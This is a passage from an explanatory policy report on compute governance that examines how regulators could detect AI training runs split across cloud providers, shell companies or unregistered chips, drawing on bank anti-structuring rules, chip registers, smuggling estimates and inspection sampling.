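In the example, about 2,600 chips together reach that speed. If the procedure used theoretical speed throughout, as the first stage does, about 1,060 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each would reach the limit. For the EU threshold, the figures would be 260 and 106 chips, and 106 chips fit in 14 ordinary servers.

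Many law-abiding customers use that many chips. A company that serves a popular chatbot would always exceed R, because the procedure does not check whether a job is training. A customer that used 3,000 chips for five hours would exceed it too, although that comes to only 2×10^22 FLOP.

The provider's size limits the number of false alarms. A provider with a million chips has room for at most 380 customers with 2,600 chips each, or about 950 with 1,060 each. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford to train leading models, and a regulator could probably question a few hundred customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could show it had trained several smaller models instead of one large one. At the EU threshold, however, the maximum number of false alarms would be ten times higher, and the procedure would need a better way to sort jobs.

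Rahman and Tajdari present their training detector as that missing piece. In their view, the defence depends on each provider's ability to recognise training, so it fails if customers can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist think that rough sorting is enough. Both have a point. The rough limits are hard to evade but catch too many people. A detector could shorten the list, but an evader could try to fool it. A regulator could use the detector to decide whom to question first, without clearing anyone on its result alone.

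Two details of the procedure also need fixing. It takes a list of jobs that are running or booked, so it would miss a stage that finished last month. The regulator would have to keep old records to link the successive stages of a run. The speed test is useful for parallel jobs, whose speeds add together, but it adds nothing for successive jobs, because their average speed can never be higher than that of the fastest one. For successive jobs, the useful test is total computation.

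The bigger weakness is that the procedure never compares one customer with another. If 12 apparently separate customers each rented 2,500 chips, together they would have the 30,000 chips in the example. Each customer's jobs would total 8.6×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, far below California's threshold. Each would also achieve a speed just under R, so the procedure would flag none of them, however much data they exchanged.

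A regulator could fix this by applying the test for parallel jobs to every pair of customers. If two customers' clusters exchanged more than D, the regulator would count their computation together until the customers explained the exchange. But providers would then have to report where each large customer's data went, which is much more sensitive than how much computation the customer used.

Heim and colleagues also expected the number of providers to limit splitting. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of the next model's training below it. This holds for a 10^27 FLOP run and a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but a developer could split a run that barely exceeds the threshold, such as the one in the example, between two providers.

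### Would the traffic stand out?

Kryś and colleagues are much less confident that anyone would notice a run divided among providers. They agree that a provider could look at how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. But they expect detection to be hard unless providers share information, because each provider sees only its own end of the exchange. They add that developers can vary the timing of synchronisation, which would remove the regular pattern Seferis and Fist hope to recognise. They think work on identifying customers and monitoring jobs is progressing too slowly.

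*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports a simulation in which distributed training could exceed every existing threshold. Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic a weak defence.

The sources disagree partly because their evidence dates from different times. Seferis and Fist cited experiments that used four servers with eight GPUs each and models of up to a billion parameters, and they doubted that the method would scale. Since then, start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters across continents, according to Kryś and colleagues, and Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions. These models are still far smaller than the leading ones, but the doubt about scale is now a weaker reason for confidence.

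Whether a split run's traffic would stand out also depends on how much data ordinary customers send. In the last row of the table, each site sends about 7 terabytes a day. That would stand out if most customers with thousands of chips send less than 1 terabyte, but not if they regularly copy large data sets and backups between sites. A training set of 15 trillion tokens alone takes up about 60 terabytes. Providers already measure this traffic, so they could find out fairly quickly.

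The best test would be a trial on real records. A provider could carry out several divided training runs alongside its normal business and ask outside analysts to find them, without telling them which customers were involved. The trial would measure the share of runs the analysts missed and the number of innocent customers they accused. It would have to include runs with infrequent synchronisation and irregular timing, and its results would apply only to that provider's mix of customers.

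The trial should also cover reinforcement learning. Transformer reports that it needs fewer updates between chips than pre-training does, which makes it easier to spread out. Chips that only generate answers send back text, which is small, so the clearest trace would probably be the new copies of the model they receive.

#### When the operator is a government

Under an international treaty, the customer, provider and government might all be on the same side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says an inspector would then be unlikely to recognise training by the size of a job, because the three would effectively be one customer, which could split a large job into smaller, harmless-looking ones. Identifying the customer wouldn't help either.

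An inspector would need traffic records that the operator could not alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures all the data entering and leaving a data centre and records a hash of it with the time. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that data. If two supposedly unrelated sites exchanged hundreds of terabytes, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hashes and explain what it was for. The system would have to cover every connection to the site.

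*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also discusses taps inside the data centre. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and have fairly open designs, so an inspector could tap them much more easily than links between chips, which carry terabytes per second. The taps would record random samples, and inspectors would need other sensors to rule out hidden channels. Taps further from the chips also reveal less about the chips' work.

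### Finding the owner behind the account

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips from one provider. Its subsidiary rents 10,000 from a second provider, and a reseller rents 10,000 from a third and passes them on to the developer. All 30,000 chips train one model. The largest total a regulator finds depends on whether it links the subsidiary's and the reseller's accounts to the developer.

| How the regulator groups the records | Largest total |
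|---|---|
| By account, at each provider separately | 3.5×10^25 FLOP |
| By account name, across all providers | 3.5×10^25 FLOP |
| By company group, across all providers | 6.9×10^25 FLOP |
| By company group, including chips obtained through resellers | 1.04×10^26 FLOP |

In the second row, the regulator needs both the providers' pooled records and the identity of the accounts' owner. Pooling alone doesn't help because the three accounts have different names, and identifying the owner doesn't help if the providers don't share what they find.

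Affiliates are the easiest case, since large companies usually disclose their subsidiaries. The law may still treat them separately. California's SB 53 combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates to determine who has the strictest duties but, on a literal reading, does not combine their computation to determine who is a frontier developer. A legislature could close this gap by using the same wording for both.

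Resellers can hide a large customer or create the appearance of one. A reseller that rents 3,000 chips to 100 small companies looks to the provider like a single large customer, and would exceed Seferis and Fist's speed limit. The reseller knows who used the chips and when, so the duty to keep records has to extend to resellers. Rules that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 would have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services.

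Runs split among shell companies are harder to detect. Providers collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details, internet addresses and device identifiers, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. They recommend the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which means finding the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. This can involve commissioning an intelligence report. Such checks would be far too expensive for everyone with a cloud account, but few companies want to rent thousands of AI chips, and those that do are already spending a great deal.

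Payment records may link customers when company documents do not. If the same parent company pays for three customers' chips, the customers are probably connected. Logins to all three accounts by the same staff or from the same devices would be further evidence. This would not prove that the customers are training one model, because a contractor might manage accounts for several unrelated clients, but it would give the regulator a reason to ask.

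#### Networks of volunteers

Some projects aim to train models without a central owner. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training, as distinct from "distributed" training, in which one company coordinates several sites. In a fully decentralised network, computers would join without anyone's approval, check one another's work and synchronise directly. No network had achieved this when they wrote in 2025, but several start-ups were working towards it.

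Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups had raised about $145 million. Folding@home, a volunteer biology project, gives a rough idea of how large a network could become. It had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first pool of computers to exceed 10^18 FLOP per second. A network training a model at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 116 days to reach the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that the comparison is loose, because training a model is very different from Folding@home's work.

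Cloud customer checks would reveal little about such a network, since many participants might use their own computers. The network's own records could be better evidence. Members must prove their work was useful before others accept it, so the network may keep a fairly complete log of contributions. A regulator could perhaps calculate the run's total computation from that log, but might still have no company to hold responsible.

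#### What US rules require so far

American efforts to identify cloud customers have mostly come from export controls. The January 2024 proposal (reproduced in Justia, 2024) would have required US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted similar checks for domestic customers that use enough computation to train leading models.

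The government has imposed some checks through export licences instead. Approval of certain chip exports to China depends partly on customer identification (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued an interim final rule on remote access. According to Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using cloud services to get around restrictions on the chips themselves. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) describes it as a limit on China's access to chips in other countries.

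These measures govern who may use the chips. Adding up the computation of a training run requires the same information about customers, but for every customer above a certain size, not just those in a restricted country.

### Pooling providers' records

A regulator could give each large customer a code and require every provider to report, under that code, the number of chips used, the hours, and the amount of computation and of data exchanged with other clusters. The regulator would add up the computation for each owner and look for clusters that exchanged a lot of data. No provider would have to show its records to another.

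Privacy is an obvious objection. Heim and colleagues stress that providers would not need to read customers' code or training data, and that at most a few hundred customers would be large enough to matter. Codes would give those customers little protection, because only a handful of companies rent 10,000 chips and anyone in the industry could probably guess which company each code belonged to. The regulator would therefore have to protect the records as confidential business information.

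Sharing usage records across borders is harder. The EU's Court of Justice has twice overturned arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Foreign customers may also fear that a government will use the records to spy on them. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share limited information with the US government. This might work among close allies but would be of little use between the United States and China.

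Sharing records directly between providers would raise competition problems, because several large providers also develop AI models or have financial ties to companies that do. These providers would learn how much computation their rivals were buying, and perhaps when a new model was in training. Seferis and Fist would allow providers to share records with each other or report them to a regulator, but reporting to a regulator is better because it avoids most of these problems.

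Heim and colleagues also worry that compliance costs could keep small providers and customers out of the market. They propose applying the duties only to providers with large clusters and having public bodies supply open-source tools. Exempting small providers is easier with a threshold of 10^26 than with the EU's 10^25. The exemption would leave a gap under the EU rule, because a provider with only a few hundred chips could host a meaningful part of a run near the threshold.

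They suggest protecting privacy by having providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would defeat the purpose of pooling. In the example with three accounts, each provider sees an ordinary customer with 10,000 chips and 3.5×10^25 FLOP, and nothing looks suspicious until somebody adds the three together. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in June 2026, has the same limitation. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

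Pooling also depends on providers being independent of their customers. Many leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do, so a provider could gain from a false report. Heim and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny in these cases, including inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Developers could also move their work to countries with weaker rules, so a scheme that covered only one country would miss part of the market.

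Transformer reports that two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, are more optimistic. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity to train leading models, even if they spread it over many sites. A regulator could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of capacity. This argument is strong for the largest runs but weaker near today's legal thresholds, which many more companies can reach.

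### How banks add up split payments

US banks have faced a similar problem for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon, it must therefore report the two deposits as one of $12,000.

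Each bank adds up only its own transactions, so the law also forbids "structuring", or arranging transactions to avoid the cash report. The ban applies even if the customer uses several banks, on different days, and keeps every payment below $10,000. Banks must also report certain suspicious transactions, including ones that seem designed to avoid the cash report. Another provision protects banks from some legal liability if they share information with one another about suspected money laundering.

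The table compares these rules with what a law on training computation would need.

| | Cash reports | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| What is added up | Cash paid in or taken out | Operations that count towards one model |
| Period | One business day | The whole of training, possibly more than a year |
| Who does the adding | Each bank, for its own branches | A regulator, across all providers |
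| Main difficulty | Identifying the person behind the payments | Identifying the owner and the model |

A regulator of computation would have fewer cases to examine than a financial regulator. American financial institutions file roughly 20 million cash reports a year, whereas only a few hundred customers might rent enough chips to matter for a 10^26 threshold. But unlike a dollar, which counts whichever account it enters, an operation counts only if it contributed to the model in question, so even a regulator with a perfect list of owners would have to work out which of an owner's jobs belonged together.

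Enforcement of the ban on structuring also shows the risk of false alarms. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which tax investigators had seized money on suspicion of structuring. In about nine out of ten, the money came from a legal source. Some owners were small businesses with reasonable explanations for their deposits. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money from an illegal source and money structured to hide another crime.

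Those findings show that a pattern of payments just below a threshold is poor evidence of a serious crime, though they don't measure how much structuring the banks miss, which is hard to know. A pattern of training jobs would be no better evidence. If a law banned splitting a run to avoid a threshold, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer used three sites to avoid the threshold, and not because it couldn't get enough electricity at one.

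## What if some chips keep no records?

Suppose 1,500 of the 30,000 chips in the example, or 5%, keep no usage records. The records from the other 28,500 add up to

28,500 × 8,640,000 × 4×10^14 ≈ 9.8×10^25 FLOP

The run took 1.04×10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, but the recorded total is below it. The recorded total would exceed the threshold only if coverage, the share of the relevant chips that are metered, were at least 96.5%.

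An inspector who knows that 95% of the chips keep records can correct the recorded total by dividing it by 0.95. This works if meters fail at random, because the unmetered chips then do about as much computation as the others. If a developer hides chips, the inspector doesn't know what fraction is metered and can't make this correction.

How many chips an inspector needs to cover also depends on what the inspector is trying to find out. Measuring the computation of one declared run requires records from nearly all of that run's chips. Making sure nobody is training a large model in secret requires accounting for nearly every AI chip in the world.

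### How many AI chips are there?

*AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, is the best public count of AI chips. It draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and covers five large designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It converts their chips into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of NVIDIA's H100.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the world's stock of AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. An H100 at 40% utilisation is about as fast as a chip in the example, so that stock could carry out more than 600 runs of the example's size at once. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, so it is probably much larger by now.

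Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Complete records from these five companies would therefore cover most of the computing capacity a regulator needs to track.

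The other 29% is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the world's capacity under "Other", and Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers less than half of the stock.

### Which chips would be missing?

Smuggled chips are the least likely to have their use reported. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected; Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

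A single developer with 660,000 H100-equivalents could carry out 22 runs like the example at once. But much of the trade seems to be in small lots. One seller in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Few companies buying at that scale could train a leading model alone.

Chips sold before metering exists are a much larger group. No AI chip now in use signs a record of its own work. Shavit warns that many older chips lack the security features his monitoring scheme needs, and that governments may be unable to add those features or even find the chips.

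If every new chip had a meter, chips with meters would soon outnumber those without. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, the older chips would make up 30% of capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. They could still carry out more than 600 runs at once until they wore out. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the general point that enough untracked chips could defeat a limit on training even if most chips were easy to track.

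Some chipmakers might also stay outside the scheme. NVIDIA's chips account for just over 60% of the capacity that Epoch AI counts, so a scheme limited to NVIDIA would miss more than a third of it. A scheme led by the United States might not include Huawei.

Gaming GPUs and other consumer hardware can train models too, though slower links between them make this inefficient. Shavit leaves them out because monitoring them would mean watching what private individuals do on their own computers. He accepts that consumer hardware and older chips limit how small a run his scheme could reliably detect.

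Finally, meters sometimes fail, so suppose 2% of the records from the 30,000-chip run are blank. The chips in a run work in step, so an inspector could fill each gap with the average for the other chips in the job, which brings the total back to 1.04×10^26 FLOP. An operator could abuse this by switching off the meters on its busiest chips. Counting every blank hour at peak speed would remove that incentive, and here it would raise the total only to 1.07×10^26 FLOP.

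### Comparing chips made with chips reporting

A register of chips would show how many are missing:

unexplained chips = chips made − unsold chips − scrapped chips − chips reporting

Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factories onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips. Every company that handled a chip on its way to the customer would be responsible for it, and the last holder would have to explain if it went missing. A register would then list each chip's unique code and its owner, who would have to report any sale or loss.

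For example, according to news reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but NVIDIA found servers holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly a newer type. Together they were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which could complete the example run in 27 days. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed did anything wrong, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the chips may have reached China.

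The same comparison would not work with today's worldwide figures. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they don't subtract chips that have gone out of service. Noticing 30,000 missing chips among 20 million would take a count accurate to 0.15%. Such accuracy is realistic only if the register lists every chip by its code.

A register also depends on sellers knowing, and disclosing, where their chips went. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 letter, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy asked the US Justice Department to examine whether NVIDIA had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips to China. The letter does not prove that NVIDIA did so, and the company did not respond to a request for comment. But a company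 that makes money from each sale may not be the best judge of whether its customers' reports are true.

### Inspecting chips at random

Inspectors have to check that the chips in the register are where they should be and that their meters work, which takes more than counting boxes. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, US prosecutors allege that a group including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro diverted servers to China and used dummy equipment to pass audits. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector would compare each chip's built-in serial number with the register, read its log and look for signs of tampering. An owner that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

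An inspector does not have to check every chip. If a share f of the registered chips is unmetered and the inspector picks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one unmetered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Unmetered share | Example | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 chips out of 30,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 300 chips out of 30,000 | 299 |
| 0.15% | 30,000 chips out of 20 million | About 2,000 |

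About 300 inspections are enough to find an unmetered chip if 1% of the chips on the register are unmetered, whether it lists 30,000 chips or 20 million. But the formula applies only to chips that the inspector could have picked, which excludes any in undeclared buildings. If 300 inspections find nothing wrong, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the registered chips are unmetered, but has learned nothing about unregistered ones.

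The inspections must also be unannounced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version of the US bill that a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" audits. An operator that knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. It could also borrow chips to fill empty racks, although checking serial numbers would catch that.

#### How many inspections would the world need?

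Shavit uses sampling for a harder task, which is to catch a chip that took part in a forbidden run. The inspector has to pick one of the run's chips, and that chip must have saved a snapshot of the model's weights recently enough to count as evidence. For a run that lasts a year, his formula simplifies to

inspections per year = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f × g)

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, f is now the share of the world's chips that the run uses, and g is the chance that a chip in the run saved a snapshot during the past month. If each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, g is 95%.

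Shavit imagined ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to make roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

That imagined world had 30 million H100-equivalents, and the real one had about 20 million by May 2026. The number of inspections is proportional to total capacity, so the same method gives about 153,000 a year for a 10^25 FLOP run and 15,300 for a 10^26 FLOP run. If capacity grows another 3.3-fold, the 10^25 FLOP run will require about half a million a year. Faster inspections or a higher threshold would help.

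The guarantee covers only runs that far exceed the threshold. A snapshot from before the threshold can't prove that a run crossed it, because the developer might have stopped there, so Shavit calculates the odds for runs of at least twice the threshold. The 30,000-chip run would be above 10^26 FLOP for only its last three and a half days. With 15,300 inspections a year, it would have a slightly better than even chance of going undetected.

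### What is left after verified use

Even at a site where the inspector has found every chip, some may have done work that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe a way to limit this, called compute accounting, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator declares what its chips did and the inspector verifies as much of this as possible, for instance by re-running parts of the work. The rest is the most that could have gone into secret training:

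remainder = capacity − verified use

Suppose the inspector has verified 1.2×10^26 FLOP over 100 days at a site with 40,000 of the example's chips. The site's capacity depends on the utilisation the chips could have reached.

| Assumed utilisation | Capacity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.38×10^26 FLOP | 1.8×10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 2.07×10^26 FLOP | 8.7×10^25 FLOP |
| 100% | 3.46×10^26 FLOP | 2.26×10^26 FLOP |

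All three remainders are above 10^25, so the inspector cannot rule out a secret run above the EU threshold. The inspector could call a secret run above California's threshold unlikely but not impossible, because it would have required average utilisation of at least 64%, slightly more than the usual range for training language models.

Verifying more of the computation would not eliminate the remainder. If the chips ran at 40% and the operator explained every operation, an inspector who assumed they could have reached 60% would still be left with 6.9×10^25 FLOP, because the calculation compares what the chips did with what they might have done. Only trustworthy readings of how hard the chips ran could remove that part of the remainder.

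The inspector could count hours instead, as Scher and Thiergart allow. The site has 96 million chip-hours in 100 days. If verified jobs filled 90 million of them, the other 6 million could have performed 8.6×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation or 1.3×10^25 at 60%. This is a much smaller range, but the inspector would have to check that no second program ran on the same chips during the verified hours.

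Recomputing activations can also create a gap between the computation an operator declares and the computation its chips perform. In the MIRI report's example, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5×10^25 FLOP because of recomputation. An inspector who verified only the declared amount would find 5×10^24 FLOP unexplained. A dishonest operator could claim to have recomputed activations when it hadn't, and use the difference for secret training.

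Scher and Thiergart suggest getting around this by showing what the chips could not have done. Some chips would be divided into pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and only slow links to the outside. A pod could serve text to customers, but its chips could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without reading any code. At the example's speed, one pod could perform at most 4.4×10^23 FLOP in 100 days, so the inspector would not need to verify what it did. The slow outside links would make it harder to serve images or video, and better methods for training over slow links could make the restriction useless.

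The inspector also has to add up the remainders from different sites. If each of 11 sites had 9.5×10^24 FLOP unexplained, a hidden run at any one site would be below the EU threshold, but a hidden run spread across all 11 could exceed California's.

### Finding chips outside the register

None of these checks can find an undeclared building. Scher and Thiergart think it would be fairly easy for a government to hide 5,000 chips at a time. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and from a distance, AI chips look much like other computers. The MIRI report therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret sites, although it recommends that intelligence agencies do both.

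Whistleblowers may be the best way to find chips that a register misses. A secret run needs engineers to train the model and people to install and repair the chips, and any of them could talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective against many kinds of cheating. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. A whistleblower probably couldn't give an accurate total for the computation used, but an address would be enough to send an inspector. This source is likely to be less useful in countries where informing is more dangerous.

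Governments could also limit the size of unregistered clusters. Under the plan Barnett describes, anyone with more than a set number of AI chips would have to move them to a monitored data centre. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the two thresholds at the speed used in the example.

| Unregistered chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
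| 300 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 2,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 5,000 | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days |

A limit of 2,000 chips might be low enough for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold of 10^25 would need a limit in the hundreds. A lower limit would cover many more owners, including universities and small companies. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering small owners tax incentives or help with infrastructure if they put their chips in large shared data centres.

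Someone trying to evade the rules could still combine many permitted clusters. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have 100,000 in total, and Scher and Thiergart argue that a government determined to break a treaty would be willing to pay 30% more to train that way. Barnett, citing Rahman's work on distributed training, suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, which would restrict the size of the model each could hold.

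Any limit would also have to fall over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability drops by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, 1,700 chips could do next year what takes 5,000 today. Barnett would therefore restrict some AI research too, which is far more drastic than keeping a register.

### Could coverage ever be high enough?

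The industry and its critics disagree even about the easier task of tracking where chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond when reporters asked for confirmation.

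The bill would do little to increase coverage in any case. The text that Rehman quotes applies to chips exported to other countries or transferred within them, so it would not create a register of chips in the United States.

Those who think high coverage is possible point out that few companies make and own AI chips. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, and the MIRI report concludes that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible with enough political will. But Barnett also warns that governments may stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, refuse to open military data centres, or not join the agreement at all. He adds that once chips have spread widely, it may be impossible to collect them.

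Epoch AI's smuggling estimate makes it hard to be optimistic about a treaty between rivals. Even the low end of its range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly ten times the number of chips in the example. A government that gathered about a tenth of them could carry out the run in secret, and inspections of registered chips would not find it. A domestic regulator has a better chance of detecting a secret run, because most of the chips belong to large companies that publish accounts, employ thousands of people and would have a lot to lose if caught with an undeclared data centre.

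Cost is a common objection. Shavit's scheme would make developers pay for the snapshots, the stored checkpoints and the re-runs. He has no firm estimate of the total cost, but notes that developers would accept an extra 1% much more readily than an extra 20%. He also notes that very strict inspections can make countries less willing to join a treaty. He proposes looking for cheaper tests and saving the expensive ones for suspicious cases.

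Privacy is harder to settle, because a scheme intrudes more as it covers more chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring consumer hardware could violate people's rights and that inspecting military sites could endanger secrets. They would exclude most ordinary computers by tracking AI chips instead of whole data centres, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use in 2024. Cameras that watch racks also reveal much less than re-running a developer's code. Scher and Thiergart still think the danger from advanced AI would outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring in most cases. Someone who considers that danger remote would want much less monitoring and would have to accept more unmetered chips.
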